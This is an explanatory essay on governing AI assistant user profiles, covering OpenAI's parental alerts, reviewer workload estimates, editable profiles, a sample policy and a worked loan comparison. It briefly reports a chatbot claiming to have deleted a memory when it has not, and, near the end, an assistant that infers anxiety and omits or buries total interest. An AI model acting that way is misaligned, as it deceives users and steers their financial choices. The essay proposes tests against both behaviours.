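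OpenAI introduced these alerts after the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that law enforcement could also receive notifications, but OpenAI said in its announcement that it was still working out when to contact the emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

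It makes sense for a human to review a profile before it affects an individual. A novelist's draft and a real plan can contain the same sentence, and a person who reads the surrounding conversation may be able to tell them apart. OpenAI admits that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger. Its announcement doesn't give the number of flags, the share that reviewers reject, or the time they take, so outsiders can't judge how well the review works.

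The workload depends mainly on the number of false alarms. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 11,335 of a million accounts in a week, of which 1,350 belonged to people in crisis. If each review takes five minutes:

11,335 × 5 / 60 ≈ 945 hours

If one employee can spend 30 hours a week reading flagged chats, the company needs about 32 reviewers for every million accounts. A service with a billion weekly users would need more than 31,000. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the work to about 196 hours a week, or seven reviewers, per million accounts. The five-minute review time is also an invented figure, and a long conversation could take much longer.

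If reviewers confirmed 90% of the real crises and rejected 95% of the false alarms, they would approve 1,215 correct alerts and 499 false ones. The share of correct alerts would rise from 12% before review to 71% among approved alerts. Reviewers would also dismiss 135 people who were in crisis, and the detector would already have missed another 150. If automation bias led reviewers to accept half of the false alarms, only about 20% of approved alerts would be correct.

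The review reduces users' privacy even when it prevents a false alert. At these rates, strangers would read the chats of 9,985 people a week who were not in crisis. Some of those chats would describe an affair, an illness or a friend's secret. People who know somebody may read their messages might stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell.

OpenAI says it will share only the information that parents or emergency responders need to protect a teenager. That limits what leaves the company, but reviewers still have to read enough to make a decision. A company could show them only the flagged message at first and let them open more of the conversation if they recorded a reason. This would protect some users' privacy, but reviewers might make more mistakes when the flagged message is misleading. For a mild response, such as adding a hotline number to an answer,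 the company can skip the review and avoid the workload and the intrusion.

### Profiles that users can inspect and correct

Users can review ordinary memory entries themselves. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles that people can inspect, revise and move from one service to another. These profiles would hold more than facts about the user. Somebody could record that they want no emotionally intense content this week, or that they prefer a quiet hotel to a photogenic one, and could also limit what the assistant may do with this information.

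The proposal combines three ways of storing a profile. Plain language lets people read and edit it. Structured fields record where an entry came from, how certain it is, when it applies, and what the system may use it for. Strings of numbers help software search the profile and match it with products or content. Users could grant a service access for one purpose, withdraw it later, and appeal against how a service had used their profile.

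This would solve the problem of inferences that look like facts, because "easily reassured" would be marked as the system's guess. But people still couldn't read the numbers, so if a user corrected the text and the system didn't update the numbers, the old description could continue to affect the answers. A readable profile that combined somebody's shopping, travel and health would also be a more tempting target for thieves, advertisers and the police. This is a position paper with no experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would keep such a profile up to date.

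Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to correct false inferences, restrict the use of true but private ones, and let temporary ones expire. Seeing the messages behind an inference helped them decide which of these to request. One participant said she would like to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

Several participants also wanted to approve each action that an outside tool took based on an inference. The researchers warn that constant requests for permission could become an unreasonable burden. People who see 20 requests a day will probably start to accept them without reading them. It seems better to ask for approval only when an inference would be sent outside the company or have a serious effect, and to let users inspect the rest whenever they like.

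The Future of Privacy Forum would have companies do more of the work. It recommends that they assess risks before launch, ask for consent to personalisation, and test whether a system wrongly attributes traits such as nationality or religion to users. It also recommends that they set retention periods by subject, so that a chat about mental health could have a different default from one about restaurants, and restrict who can obtain a profile, including law enforcement.

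FPF warns that a chatbot can tell a user it has deleted a memory when it hasn't, so companies need to test that deletion removes the entry rather than hiding it temporarily. FPF also says that processing data on the user's device can keep intimate details off the company's servers, but this may not be possible when the assistant needs a large context or has to reason through many steps.

### A sample policy

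These proposals can be combined with the written triggers and bans into one policy. The following version is for a general assistant:

| Part of the policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Default | A profile has no influence on an answer unless a published rule permits it. |
| Permitted effects | The assistant may use facts that the user has stated to fit suggestions on the same subject. Any other effect needs its own rule with a named trigger. |
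| Storage | The company keeps entries for general help, safety and advertising in separate stores, and software for one purpose can't read the others. It doesn't store inferred emotions for general help or advertising. |
| Expiry | Every entry has an end date. A mention of money trouble lasts 90 days, and a peanut allergy lasts until the user deletes it. |
| Log | The system records each entry it uses, the message the entry came from, and the rule that allowed its use. |
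| Notice | A short line under the answer names the entries that affected it and lets the user switch them off. |
| Appeal | Users can correct ordinary entries themselves. An employee reviews disputes about safety flags and account restrictions, and can reverse them. |
| Testing | The company runs paired-profile tests before each update and at regular intervals, and publishes the results. |

Employees would approve each new rule and look at the test results before a release. They would read individual chats only when a serious action depended on it or when a user appealed.

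The rule about stated facts is deliberately broad, so that nobody has to write separate policies for topics such as camera equipment. As a result, testers can't try every fact a user might state. They would have to test a sample and concentrate on subjects like money and health, where a bad answer can do the most harm.

The log is also a risk, because a list of every time the assistant used somebody's allergy or debts is another behavioural profile. The company should delete log entries too, but if it deletes them quickly, a user who complains late will have no evidence. Keeping them for perhaps six months, in a store the model can't read, would be a reasonable compromise.

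### The two loans under the policy

Suppose the user mentions the missed card payment on 3 March and also says that they can't pay more than £200 a month. A month later, they ask about the two loans. The policy would work like this:

1. The system stores both statements, each with a link to the original message and an end date. It also infers "anxious about money, easily reassured", but the storage software rejects this entry as an inferred emotion.
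2. When the user asks for the comparison, separate software looks for rules that apply. The £200 limit is a stated fact on the same subject. The missed payment triggers the rule proposed earlier, so the assistant must state the total interest and offer details of free debt advice.
3. The model receives the £200 limit and the instruction about interest and debt advice. It doesn't receive the chats or the payment history.
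4. The assistant explains that the three-year loan costs about £247 a month, which is over the limit. The five-year loan costs about £158 a month but adds roughly £600 in interest. It also mentions the free debt advice.
5. A line under the answer reads "Based on your £200 limit and a missed payment you mentioned in March", and the system logs both uses.
6. The user replies that they paid the card bill the next morning and can now afford £260 a month. The system updates the limit, marks the payment problem as solved, and compares the loans again. The three-year loan is now affordable and costs less overall.

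The first answer favours the five-year loan, as the answer based on the "anxious" label might have, but the user can see why and correct it.

The storage software will sometimes fail. It might accept "prefers encouragement when discussing money" as an ordinary preference. The default rule is a second barrier, because the user never stated this preference and no other rule permits its use. But it works only if the system has correctly recorded the entry as an inference. Testers can check both barriers by planting such labels in test accounts and running a paired-profile test.

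### When the model makes the inference itself

The policy controls what the assistant receives from the profile, but not what the assistant infers from the question. Suppose the user writes, "Sorry, I know I should have sorted this out ages ago, but which of these loans is less awful?" The assistant may treat this as a sign of anxiety, give a soothing answer and fail to mention the extra interest.

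Most of the policy's protections then fail. Because nothing has entered the store, there is no entry to expire or for the user to correct, and the log and the notice are blank. A paired-profile test would also miss the problem, because the model can make the same inference from the prompt each time.

Testers would have to vary the wording instead. They could write 200 loan questions, each in a calm version and a worried one with the same figures, and count how many answers state the total interest. If 184 answers to the calm versions did (92%) but only 148 answers to the worried ones did (74%), testers could see that worried people were getting less information. They wouldn't need to know whether the model had represented the user as anxious. A difference in tone would be acceptable, and many worried users would welcome it.

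The remedy in this case is a rule that every loan comparison must state the total interest, whoever asks. Software can check for the figure before the user sees the answer, and the rule works whether the omission came from a stored label, the wording of the question or a habit from training. The system would then need to know about the missed payment only to offer debt advice.

Such rules cover only the facts somebody thought to list. An assistant could state the interest and still steer a worried user by putting the five-year loan first, calling it "the manageable option" and leaving the extra £600 to the last line. Software that looks for the figure would pass this answer. A human reviewer could catch the problem before the model's release by reading the answers to a calm user and a worried user side by side, without knowing which was which, and marking where the advice differed.
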